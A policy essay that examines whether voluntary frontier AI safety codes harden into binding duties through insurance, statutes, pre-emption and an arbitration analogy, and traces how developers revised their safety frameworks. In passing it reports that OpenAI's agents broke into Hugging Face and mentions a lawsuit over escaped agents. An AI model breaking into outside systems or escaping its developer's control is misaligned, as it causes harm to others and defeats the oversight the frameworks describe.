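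CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, and that state regulators approved over 80% of the requests. W.R. Berkley wants to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A customer could lose cover under that wording just because a plaintiff's lawyer mentioned AI in the complaint.

Insurers that file for an exclusion may not use it. AIG secured permission but said it had no current plans to use it, and an insurance lawyer told Jergler that nobody would know how widely insurers apply the exclusions until customers renew their policies. The "retreat" that CSIS describes is therefore partly a forecast. CSIS also reproduces a chart that marks 90 of 112 combinations of AI risk and policy type as excluded, but that count overstates the problem because nobody expects a cyber policy to pay for every kind of loss. Fathom, the non-profit that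 sponsored the CSIS study, developed the system of licensed private verifiers that the study recommends.

A blanket exclusion for AI gives companies no insurance incentive to follow an AI code, and neither does a policy that doesn't mention AI. The exclusion removes cover from careful and careless companies alike, and following a code doesn't restore it.

A small specialist market works differently. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how an applicant governs its AI. Munich Re agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the system exceeds it. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer in cover for failures such as invented answers.

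The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up that writes cover of up to $50 million, is the clearest case of an insurer making an AI standard binding. Customers must be certified against AIUC-1, a standard for the safety and reliability of AI agents, and outside evaluators test them every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, became a named policyholder in February 2026.

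AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents as products, and it does not require developers to follow the GPAI code, the Seoul commitments or their own safety frameworks. No insurer is publicly known to require any frontier AI code. Policies are private contracts, so a confidential one might contain such a condition, but insurers that advertise their AI standards would have little reason to hide it. AXA XL has an obvious motive to be the first to do so. Since 2024 it has offered cover for some violations of the EU's AI Act to companies that build or run their own generative models, and following the GPAI code is one way for a model's developer to avoid such violations.

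Trout and colleagues want reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to encourage recognition of certain standards, possibly as a minimum requirement for cover. A condition set by reinsurers could spread quickly, since many insurers depend on the same few reinsurers.

### Too large to insure

Anthropic published the prospectus for its initial public offering on 26 October 2026. In it, the company warned that its current insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm AI incidents could cause, Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe.

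Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly because investors may sue over one they left out, so listing a risk does not mean the company expects it to happen. But *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a much smaller loss than a catastrophe would cause. OpenAI had secured cover of up to about $300 million for AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report that CSIS cites.

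For an ordinary business that uses a chatbot, $25 million or $50 million of insurance may cover any claim it is likely to face. If so, it has a lot to lose by breaking the policy's terms. A frontier developer's insurance covers only a small part of its possible losses, so its insurer has much less influence. If a developer paid $30 million a year for $300 million of cover, a 25% discount would save it $7.5 million. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion, or $2.7 billion a month, so a precaution that delayed an important model by a few weeks could easily cost more than the discount, or even the whole premium.

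A developer can also insure itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up "captives", subsidiaries that exist to insure their parent. A captive is unlikely to require its parent to follow a code the parent dislikes.

Developers also pass much of the risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months. The main exception is for intellectual property claims, which the large developers promise to cover. So if a model's bad medical advice injures a patient, the hospital's insurer may pay most of the cost. The insurer's conditions bind the hospital rather than the developer, but they could require the hospital to buy only from developers that follow a particular code. A single hospital has little bargaining power because there are so few frontier developers, but a condition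 shared by several large insurers would be harder for a developer to ignore.

### Did cyber insurance improve security?

Insurers have sold cyber cover since the late 1990s. Cyber risk, like AI risk, changes quickly and is hard to observe from outside, so if insurers are good at turning voluntary standards into requirements, there should be evidence of it in the cyber market.

Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, matched the questions and requirements in insurers' application forms to the controls in three standards: ISO 27001, NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and the UK's Cyber Essentials. They found reasonable coverage in places, but the forms underrepresented best practice overall. The gaps were particularly large for procedures, governance, and incident response and recovery. This is a bad sign for frontier AI codes, which consist largely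 of rules about who decides what and how a company responds when a model becomes dangerous. Because the study examined application forms, it cannot tell us what customers do after they complete them.

*Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (MacColl, Nurse and Sullivan, 2021), a study for the British think tank RUSI, drew on interviews with people in government, industry and business. It identified several ways insurers could encourage better security, all with significant limitations, and concluded that insurance had contributed less than policymakers and businesses might hope.

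American insurers must file their policy wording, questionnaires and pricing formulas with state regulators. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* used these filings to examine what insurers cover, what they ask and how they set premiums. According to *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts*, a 2017 version of that work found few exclusions that prescribed security procedures, although most policies excluded dishonest acts. The early policies had excluded customers who neglected their security. If those early policies were typical, insurers had dropped some of their most demanding terms by 2017.

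Competition is a likely reason that cyber insurers kept their assessments light. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that brokers and clients could otherwise take their business elsewhere. Long questionnaires didn't show how a company had configured its defences, so insurers set most premiums by revenue or industry. A company that invested in security often paid no less for its cover. Insurers were also poor at predicting losses. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

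Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers sometimes reduced liability without reducing risk. After an attack, the lawyers an insurer provided might discourage investigators from recording which safeguards had been missing, in case a plaintiff obtained the record. That also prevented the insurer from learning which safeguards work.

Trout (2026) gives the main reply in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He works for AIUC, so he has a stake in the answer, but he concedes a good deal to the sceptics. He points out that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain controls, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits insurers with making that control standard. Software companies and regulators were promoting it too, so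 it is hard to know how much of the change insurers caused.

Trout also argues that insurers can correct bad incentives. When one developer pays for safety research, its rivals also benefit, so each developer does too little. An insurer that covers several developers gains more from the research than any one of them does, much as a fire insurer gains when a fireproof house protects the insured houses next door. Trout adds that even crude premiums would discourage risky expansion if they rose with the scale at which a company deployed its models. They may, but a premium based only on scale is the same for careful and careless developers of the same size, so it gives them no reason to follow a code.

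None of these studies compares breaches at similar companies with and without an insurer's requirements, which would be the most useful test. The evidence favours the sceptics on broad standards and Trout on single, checkable measures. Insurers are therefore more likely to require a few items from an AI code, such as an outside test before release, than the whole code. Better information could change this, and the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may provide some. In a May 2026 paper cited by CSIS, the insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argue that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated and that a dedicated market will develop, as it did for cyber risks.

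### Compulsory insurance

If developers had to buy insurance, they could not avoid its conditions by going uninsured. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has called on governments to require liability insurance for AI companies, as they do for nuclear power. A mandate also needs liability rules. Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's expert group on frontier models that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that will never have to pay for a harm has little reason to insure against it.

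In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) rejects a broad insurance mandate covering everyday risks. He proposes a narrow one for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, and would ban captive insurers that cover only their parent company. Ideally, the insurer would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders, so the big developers would in effect insure one another.

The American nuclear industry is an example of how insurers could make a voluntary code binding. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to write standards and inspect plants. Their mutual insurer then made membership a condition of cover, so a utility that left the voluntary body would also lose its insurance.

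The usual objection to insuring catastrophic AI losses is that they can't be pooled. If 1,000 shops each have a 1% chance of a fire in a given year, an insurer can expect about ten claims and will rarely see more than twenty. If all 1,000 instead depend on one AI model with a 1% chance of failing disastrously each year, the insurer still expects ten claims a year on average, but it will get none in most years and 1,000 in a bad one, so it has to hold enough money to pay them all. AI risk is closer to the second case because three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

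Trout accepts that pooling works poorly for such risks, but argues that an insurer with a lot of its own money at stake will study them, monitor developers and insist on safeguards. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 per reactor per year, which proved roughly right. A government report had put it at 1 in 20,000. But reactors are few and fixed in place. CSIS points out that companies have built the same AI models into millions of business processes, and the models change every few months.

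An insurer also can't lose more than its capital, so harm beyond that point makes no difference to its finances. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that the same is true of a company once damages would bankrupt it and exhaust its insurance. It recommends punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

Governments have dealt with this in other industries by covering the largest losses themselves. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each American nuclear operator buys private insurance, the whole industry contributes to a second layer after a large accident, and the federal government stands behind both. Trout and colleagues outline an AI version with about $500 million of private cover and an industry fund in the low tens of billions. That would pay for a repeat of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, which cost roughly $10 billion worldwide. It would cover only a tiny fraction of the losses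 from a pandemic like Covid-19, which cost the United States alone an estimated $16 trillion.

A compulsory mutual would also, in effect, let rival companies decide who may build frontier models, because a developer it refused to insure could not legally operate. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a similar power that coal producers held over their competitors. Trout notes that antitrust law would forbid the mutual from excluding developers arbitrarily. It would need a written safety standard that it applied to every member alike, and the existing codes would be an obvious starting point.

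## How codes are weakened, abandoned or overridden before they bind

Companies may stop following a code or rewrite it before legislatures, courts or insurers take it up, and these bodies can give force only to what the code still contains. Governments can also undo a binding rule that a code helped to produce, and insurers can exclude AI from their policies, which removes the conditions they had set for covering it.

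### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on the July 2023 commitments: the seven original signatories, eight that joined that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The paper split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

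The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. They also did badly on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34% and eight scored zero. The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking and similar labels on AI-made audio and images, but many companies got those points automatically because they don't make models that generate audio or images.

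A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reason not to describe how they guard their model weights, so the 17% probably makes weight security look worse than it was. The score for rewards is harder to excuse, because a reward can attract reports only if people know about it.

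The first seven signers averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the first group's business. If so, the code partly described what those companies were doing anyway, and the later signers could sign without changing much because nobody was checking.

The Seoul commitments contain one promise that is easy to check, which is to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Four more companies joined the original sixteen, but in December 2025 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted only twelve of the twenty as having published one.

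*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could have done much better without inventing anything. The grades cover what companies wrote, not what they did, and the companies never promised to meet this standard. The grades are more useful as a guide to how much a court could enforce. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept in terms an outsider could verify.

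### OpenAI's revisions

OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025 with the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new version no longer tracks persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale. OpenAI explained that the framework now covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion doesn't meet its criteria. It said it would address persuasion through its usage rules and misuse investigations. OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research, partly because nobody can study nuclear weapons fully without classified information.

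The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument about persuasion unconvincing. He pointed out that the first version set a Critical threshold for content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief. A model that persuasive seems capable of causing severe harm.

Fortune (2025) also reported that OpenAI, which had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk", would now consider releasing a "high risk" model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The change is smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. But the old rule required that risk to be rated medium or lower, while the new one lets OpenAI's leaders decide whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. An outsider would struggle to show that they decided wrongly.

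A review titled *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new version for its clearer structure and for covering misaligned models that OpenAI uses internally, but concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because it doesn't specify how sure the company has to be that its safeguards work.

The framework was tested in August 2026. Under its second version, OpenAI is to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber abilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, reported that OpenAI could not rule out such abilities in its Astra model, and was pausing work and slowing the model down. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the threshold, the first of the company's models to do so. So a voluntary framework can burden a company in practice. The new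 monitoring alone added about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

As that headline indicates, OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that month. OpenAI had said in the second version that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. But this meant OpenAI was writing the standard for its most dangerous models just when it had one to release.

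### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models improved faster than its safeguards, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. This promise did not depend on what other developers did.

The early revisions were modest. Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Version 2.0 of the policy, in October 2024, extended the interval between tests to six months, which Anthropic said would prevent rushed and poorer tests. In May 2025 the company changed a footnote so that its next level of security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic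 called this a minor revision, but it relaxed the standard in the same month that it put that level of security into use and had to meet it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the promise to pause regardless of competitors. It separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy also introduced regular risk reports, some with outside review, and a public roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments.

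Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. First, its tests could no longer settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company couldn't argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had done less than it hoped. Third, one company might not be able to reach the highest levels of security alone, since a RAND report had described the top level as "currently not possible". Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

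Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had simply broken its word. That seems fair for the pause promise, which was meant to hold even when keeping it became difficult. But Anthropic explained itself at length, and not every later change weakened the policy. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, the power to approve the outside reviewers.

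Google DeepMind and xAI explained their changes less well. Stelling and colleagues compared the 2025 versions of their frameworks. DeepMind had defined one threshold for AI research partly as a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but its new version refers only to "historical rates". In February, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some emergencies. By August, xAI had dropped the testing commitment and wrote that "we may notify" the authorities.

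### Permission to relax if rivals do

Several frameworks let a company adjust its safeguards to what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much its model adds to the risk competitors have already created, but has no similar list of conditions.

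Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy had a clause of this kind, under which it might lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, because the extra risk from its own model would then be small. Version 3.0 adds two promises to take more care, which also depend on rivals. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such a case, it will match their precautions or delay. Neither promise applies in a tight race where even one close competitor cannot make that case, although a promise to delay would matter most in a tight race.

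These clauses can also lead companies to weaken their safeguards in turn. Suppose developer A drops a safeguard because its effect is small next to the risk from B's model. B can then drop one of its own because A's model has become more dangerous. Each step adds little to the existing risk, but after ten steps both companies' safeguards may be far weaker than when they started. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's slows this down, since two companies can't both meet that condition indefinitely while weakening their own. There is still some case for such clauses, because a developer that keeps expensive safeguards while customers move to a careless rival may lose business without making anyone safer.

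### Does the threat of enforcement weaken codes?

A law that holds companies to their own promises gives their lawyers a reason to soften those promises. If this is why frameworks have weakened, most of the weakening should have come after a law passed or became likely, and companies covered by the law should have weakened their frameworks more than companies outside it. Lawyers would also have removed deadlines, numbers and the word "will" before they weakened general aims. Internal emails would be the best evidence of companies' motives, and a lawsuit might eventually make some public.

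If the science changed instead, revisions should go in both directions, and each should follow from something the company learned.

| Date | Revision | Law at the time |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion and adds its clause on rivals | No US law required a framework; the EU code was in draft |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its security standard | The same |
| August 2025 | xAI replaces firm promises with "may" | EU duties had just begun; SB 53 was before California's legislature |
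| September 2025 | Google DeepMind makes some thresholds vaguer | SB 53 was days from becoming law |
| February 2026 | Anthropic ends its promise to pause alone | SB 53 was in force |

The first two revisions came too early for SB 53 to explain them, although companies could already see that the EU's rules were coming. xAI's change fits the claim best. The science of testing models doesn't explain why a company would stop promising to call the police, and a cautious lawyer would choose the word "may". xAI had also just signed the safety chapter of the EU code. But this is a guess based on timing and wording, and xAI gave no clear reason.

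Only the timing of Anthropic's case fits the claim. The company complained of too little regulation, and its account of ambiguous tests is specific enough to be believable. But ambiguous tests can't be the whole explanation, because uncertainty about whether a model is dangerous is normally a reason for more caution, and Anthropic says it applied the safeguards in uncertain cases. The argument about rivals therefore seems to have mattered more, as it did in OpenAI's clause.

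The clearest effect of California's SB 53 so far has been to make companies split their promises between two documents. Anthropic's policy leaves legal duties such as SB 53's to "separate compliance frameworks". In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework explaining how it meets SB 53 and the EU code, and kept its Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI, 2026). A developer can now argue that SB 53 binds it only to the compliance document, which would leave its more ambitious promises outside the statute. California could reply that the statute defines a framework broadly enough to cover both documents. Even if that argument failed, the law against deceiving customers would still apply to the voluntary one.

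The split can also bring back a dropped promise. The contents page of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists "harmful manipulation" among its risk tiers, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The EU code requires signatories to assess these four risks. A year after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion voluntarily, the document it wrote for regulators included a closely related risk. This is evidence against the simple form of the claim, because enforcement here broadened a company's written commitments.

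OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, even urged governments to "enact safety and security requirements". A company gives up little by asking for this, and the call for "harmonized frameworks" could also be a request to replace the state laws. A better test of OpenAI's support for regulation will be whether its rewritten Preparedness Framework still promises continuous monitoring, now that California is reportedly suing over that promise.

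### Revoked orders

Rules made by executive order are the easiest to undo. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the voluntary commitments companies made in 2023. Those commitments outlasted the binding duty because a president cannot cancel a company's own pledge.

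According to Liu, the administration also turned the AI Safety Institute, a federal body that tested models, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and shifted its work from safety towards security. A later president could just as quickly cancel the voluntary review of unreleased models that Trump ordered in June 2026.

### Two kinds of pre-emption

An executive order can't displace a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling that the state law is unconstitutional. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In an executive order that December, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws the administration considered burdensome. Pre-emption remained a threat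 at the start of December 2026, but SB 53 was still in force and the New York and Illinois laws were still due to start in January.

The effect of pre-emption on the codes depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. Suppose a developer's framework promises two outside tests before each release, and SB 53 makes that promise enforceable. If Congress only forbids states to regulate frontier models, the developer could skip the tests without breaking SB 53, and the promise would again depend mostly on reputation. If Congress instead replaces the state rule with a federal duty to follow a published framework, enforced by a federal agency, the promise would bind the developer in all fifty states. The draft Great American AI Act is closer to the second approach.

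A federal law can be binding and still be much weaker than the state law it replaces. In 2003 California passed a law that banned most unsolicited commercial email and let recipients sue for $1,000 per message, starting on 1 January 2004. In December 2003 Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which let companies send such email until the recipient opted out and displaced most of California's law before that law took effect.

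CAN-SPAM left states free to punish falsehood and deception in commercial email. A similar exception would matter a great deal for AI, because California's case against OpenAI rests on general laws on public nuisance and misleading the public. A narrow pre-emption clause could override SB 53 without affecting that lawsuit, while a broad one might block both.

Federal pressure can also change state law without pre-emption, as in Colorado, where the legislature replaced its AI act before any court had ruled on the lawsuit challenging it.

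### A privacy code that never became law

The Obama administration's Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights shows how a code can fail without being revoked. In February 2012 the White House published seven principles for companies that handle personal data, including individual control, transparency and security. Companies, privacy groups and others were to turn these into detailed codes of conduct for particular industries. If a company publicly adopted a code, the Federal Trade Commission could hold it to that promise under its existing power over deception. Obama also promised to work with Congress to put the principles into law.

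The talks produced little. A group drafted a code on privacy notices for mobile apps in 2013, but in June 2015 the privacy groups walked out of talks on facial recognition. They had asked that companies be required to get consent before using the technology to identify a stranger on the street, and industry representatives would not agree even to that. Companies had little reason to compromise because they could carry on as before without a code.

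The administration published its draft statute in February 2015. It would have let the commission enforce the principles directly and protected companies that followed a code the commission had approved. Industry and privacy groups both attacked the draft, and no member of Congress sponsored it. Liu notes that privacy groups objected partly because it would pre-empt stronger state laws.

Liu thinks today's AI debate clearly resembles the privacy debate, and at the federal level it does. Like the proposed federal privacy statute, the Great American AI Act began as a discussion draft that would displace state laws. The large difference is in the states. California didn't pass its own general privacy law until 2018, three years after the federal draft failed. But it had already made AI safety frameworks compulsory before the Great American AI Act appeared, so state laws will remain if Congress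 does nothing this time.

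## Does the arbitration precedent carry over to frontier AI?

The case for expecting AI codes to go the way of arbitration's guidelines has four steps:

1. Arbitration guidelines became expected practice without a legislature making anyone follow them.
2. Certain conditions explain this. The same people decide case after case, the formal rules leave a gap, the guidelines build on existing practice, the people who apply them can comply cheaply, and institutions adopt or keep citing them.
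3. Frontier AI codes meet those conditions.
4. So frontier AI codes will harden too.

The history mostly supports the opening claim, although lawyers resisted the Party Representation Guidelines. The explanation in the second step is plausible but rests on a handful of codes. The conclusion goes too far even if the earlier steps are true, because the IBA's codes usually went no further than becoming expected practice. On that evidence, developers who depart from a code should expect to have to explain why, but not to be penalized.

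The weakest step is the claim that frontier AI codes meet the conditions.

### No standing body of judges

Arbitrators follow the IBA's codes largely because they sit on many cases alongside colleagues who notice what they do. No such group decides disputes about frontier AI. The judge who hears California's suit against OpenAI may never see another case about escaped agents, and has no professional ties to the people who wrote the GPAI code.

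The EU's AI Office comes closest to the arbitration precedent, since it deals with the same developers repeatedly. Mätzler reports that it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on the models, all of which should bring it cases. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. But it is a single, small office, and if its leaders lost interest in outside testing, no wider profession would continue to expect it.

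Auditors and certifiers could become that profession. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that governments authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. A developer that opted in would have to meet a heightened standard of care, and in return the law would protect it from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models. The certifiers' staff would examine one developer after another and probably come to share views about what is acceptable, as arbitrators have.

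The difficulty with applying the arbitration precedent is that a developer would choose its certifier alone and might well prefer a lenient one. In arbitration, two opponents choose the tribunal, so an arbitrator known for favouring one side will struggle to get appointed by the other. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but they would have to replace the check that the opposing party provides in arbitration.

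Decided cases on frontier AI codes are scarce too. The Colombian court that relied on the Conflicts Guidelines could cite 106 ICC disputes in which they had come up. A lawyer arguing that a frontier AI code reflects accepted practice has nothing comparable to cite, because no court appears to have decided a case on such a code and the Commission has not yet found a breach of the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

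A few EU decisions could make up for this because they will be public, while most arbitral awards are confidential. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a developer's chatbot. The Office must publish its decisions against those companies, including their names.

### Cost and competition

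An arbitrator can comply with the Conflicts Guidelines by writing a short letter, while an AI developer may have to delay a release or pay for much more monitoring, as OpenAI did with Astra.

Some measures in the codes are much easier for developers to meet than others, though, and these have been the most widely adopted. CSIS compared nine bills, codes and proposals and found four measures in all of them: developers must have a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. The leading companies were already doing these things in some form, and most of the texts let them decide how much is enough. Measures that could delay a release or shut down a model have fared worse. For example, Newsom vetoed a bill that included a shutdown duty, and legislators dropped audits from SB 53.

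The arbitration precedent seems to carry over to publishing and explaining, but much less to expensive precautions. That is unfortunate, because those precautions would probably do more to prevent an accident.

Competition also rewards arbitrators for following the codes, because a reputation for doing so helps them win appointments. Developers instead compete on what their models can do and how soon they release them, and several frameworks let a company relax its safeguards if a rival has weaker ones. Developers can't easily solve this by coordinating in private. Ball points out that sharing safety information directly could break antitrust law, so they need a go-between.

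There are also very few frontier developers. Ball sees this as an advantage, since regulators can watch a small number of firms fairly easily and the rest of the industry is likely to copy them. But with so few firms, a single refusal does more to weaken a norm. If one of six developers ignores a code, its lawyers can argue that the industry has no settled practice, whereas the Conflicts Guidelines remain the norm even if one arbitrator among thousands ignores them.

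Frontier AI codes do better on two conditions. There is a gap to fill, because the AI Act's duties are very general and most countries have no frontier AI law. The GPAI code also has stronger institutional support than the IBA ever had, since the Commission has endorsed it and enforces the statute behind it. But that support extends only as far as the Commission's powers. An arbitrator who gets used to the Rules on Evidence in Geneva will probably also use them in Singapore, whereas a developer that follows the GPAI code only to satisfy the Commission has no reason to apply it to a model it doesn't offer in Europe.

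### Were the codes written too early?

Between 2023 and March 2025, several arbitration bodies published guidance on using AI in arbitration. In *Soft Law for Anxious Minds and Imaginary Problems* (Wolters Kluwer), Leonardo Souza-McMurtrie argues that they should have waited, because good soft law starts from what people already do. The 19 practitioners who drafted the IBA's Conflicts Guidelines had 13 national reports to work from, built their lists from recurring situations, and debated drafts in public sessions in Durban and San Francisco. The bodies that issued the AI guidance had almost no cases to learn from.

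As evidence, Souza-McMurtrie compares four of the texts. They share values such as transparency and human control, but differ on whether anyone has to disclose the use of AI. A Silicon Valley arbitration centre says disclosure is generally unnecessary. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators implies it may be required and lets arbitrators order it. Vienna's arbitration centre suggests discussing the question early in the case, and the American Arbitration Association's principles don't address it. Depending on which text applies, an arbitrator using the same tool might need the parties' consent, only have to tell them, or have to do neither.

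The frontier codes and the laws built on them differ similarly on outside testing. The GPAI code usually requires it, SB 53 leaves it optional, and Illinois requires a compliance audit instead.

The criticism fits capability thresholds best. The IBA's drafters already knew what a conflict of interest looked like, but AI developers wrote down what they would do at dangerous levels of capability before any of their models had reached them. When the models got close, Anthropic's tests proved inconclusive and OpenAI was still rewriting its framework.

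It fits safety frameworks less well, because SB 53 codified what the major developers were already doing, though the practice was barely two years old. The risks are also no longer imaginary, now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face.

Souza-McMurtrie's advice to wait is also much riskier for frontier AI. If an arbitrator has an undisclosed conflict, a court can annul the award and the parties can start again, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them. Frontier models also change every few months, so drafters who wait for practice to settle may never write anything. It seems better to write rules early and revise them often, as the AI Office plans to do with the GPAI code.

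The guidance on AI in arbitration may be a useful test of whether tribunals will adopt a code based on very little established practice. Like the IBA's codes, it has repeat decision-makers, low costs and institutional sponsors. If tribunals do adopt it, the short history of the frontier AI codes should be a weaker reason to doubt that they can become binding.

### Statutes can do the work instead

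Frontier AI codes only partly meet the arbitration conditions, but they may still become binding. Those conditions explain how a code can gain authority without a government promoting it, and governments are promoting several of the AI codes.

California made safety frameworks compulsory about two years and four months after the first one appeared, whereas the IBA's rules on evidence took more than two decades to become standard practice. AI rules also have more powerful enforcers than any in arbitration. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

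The Commission could already make a company's commitments about its models binding. The European Parliament and Council used the Omnibus to give the AI Office a similar power over systems such as a developer's chatbot. If a developer under investigation offered to follow a code's rule on outside testing, the office could make that offer binding and fine the developer for skipping a test.

This is a good reason to expect faster hardening than in arbitration, but it is a separate argument and doesn't support the analogy. Liu's comparison of the NIST framework with Obama's privacy principles suggests that hardening by this route depends on whether the government already has power over the companies concerned. Obligations created by statute are also easier to lose than those that rest on arbitrators' habits, because a legislature can repeal them. Colorado's legislature repealed a statutory duty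 to manage AI risks before it took effect.

### What past codes say about the odds

Nobody seems to have measured what share of voluntary codes eventually become binding. The largest survey of AI soft law, which Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant drew on for Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, identified 634 programmes from 2001 to 2019. Public bodies created 36% of them. About 30% had a publicly mentioned mechanism for enforcement or implementation, such as a committee or a set of indicators.

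That 30% is the share of programmes with enforcement mechanisms, so it can't serve as a base rate for codes becoming binding. The IBA's codes succeeded without such a mechanism, and the Obama administration's privacy principles failed even though it planned from the start to have them enforced. The survey also ended too early to capture much hardening, since about 90% of the programmes dated from 2017 or later. Its programmes covered topics ranging from education to job losses, whereas the frontier codes cover a few companies and a few severe risks.

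A smaller sample of closer cases gives some idea of how long codes take to become binding. The NIST framework became compulsory after about three years, mainly for federal agencies. Online platforms signed an EU code on disinformation in 2018, but it became a formal part of the EU's regime for large platforms only in July 2025, with outside auditors checking whether signatories keep to it. Twitter had left by then. Among the main frontier codes, only the safety frameworks have clearly gone from a promise to a legal duty, while the GPAI code had legal effect from the beginning.

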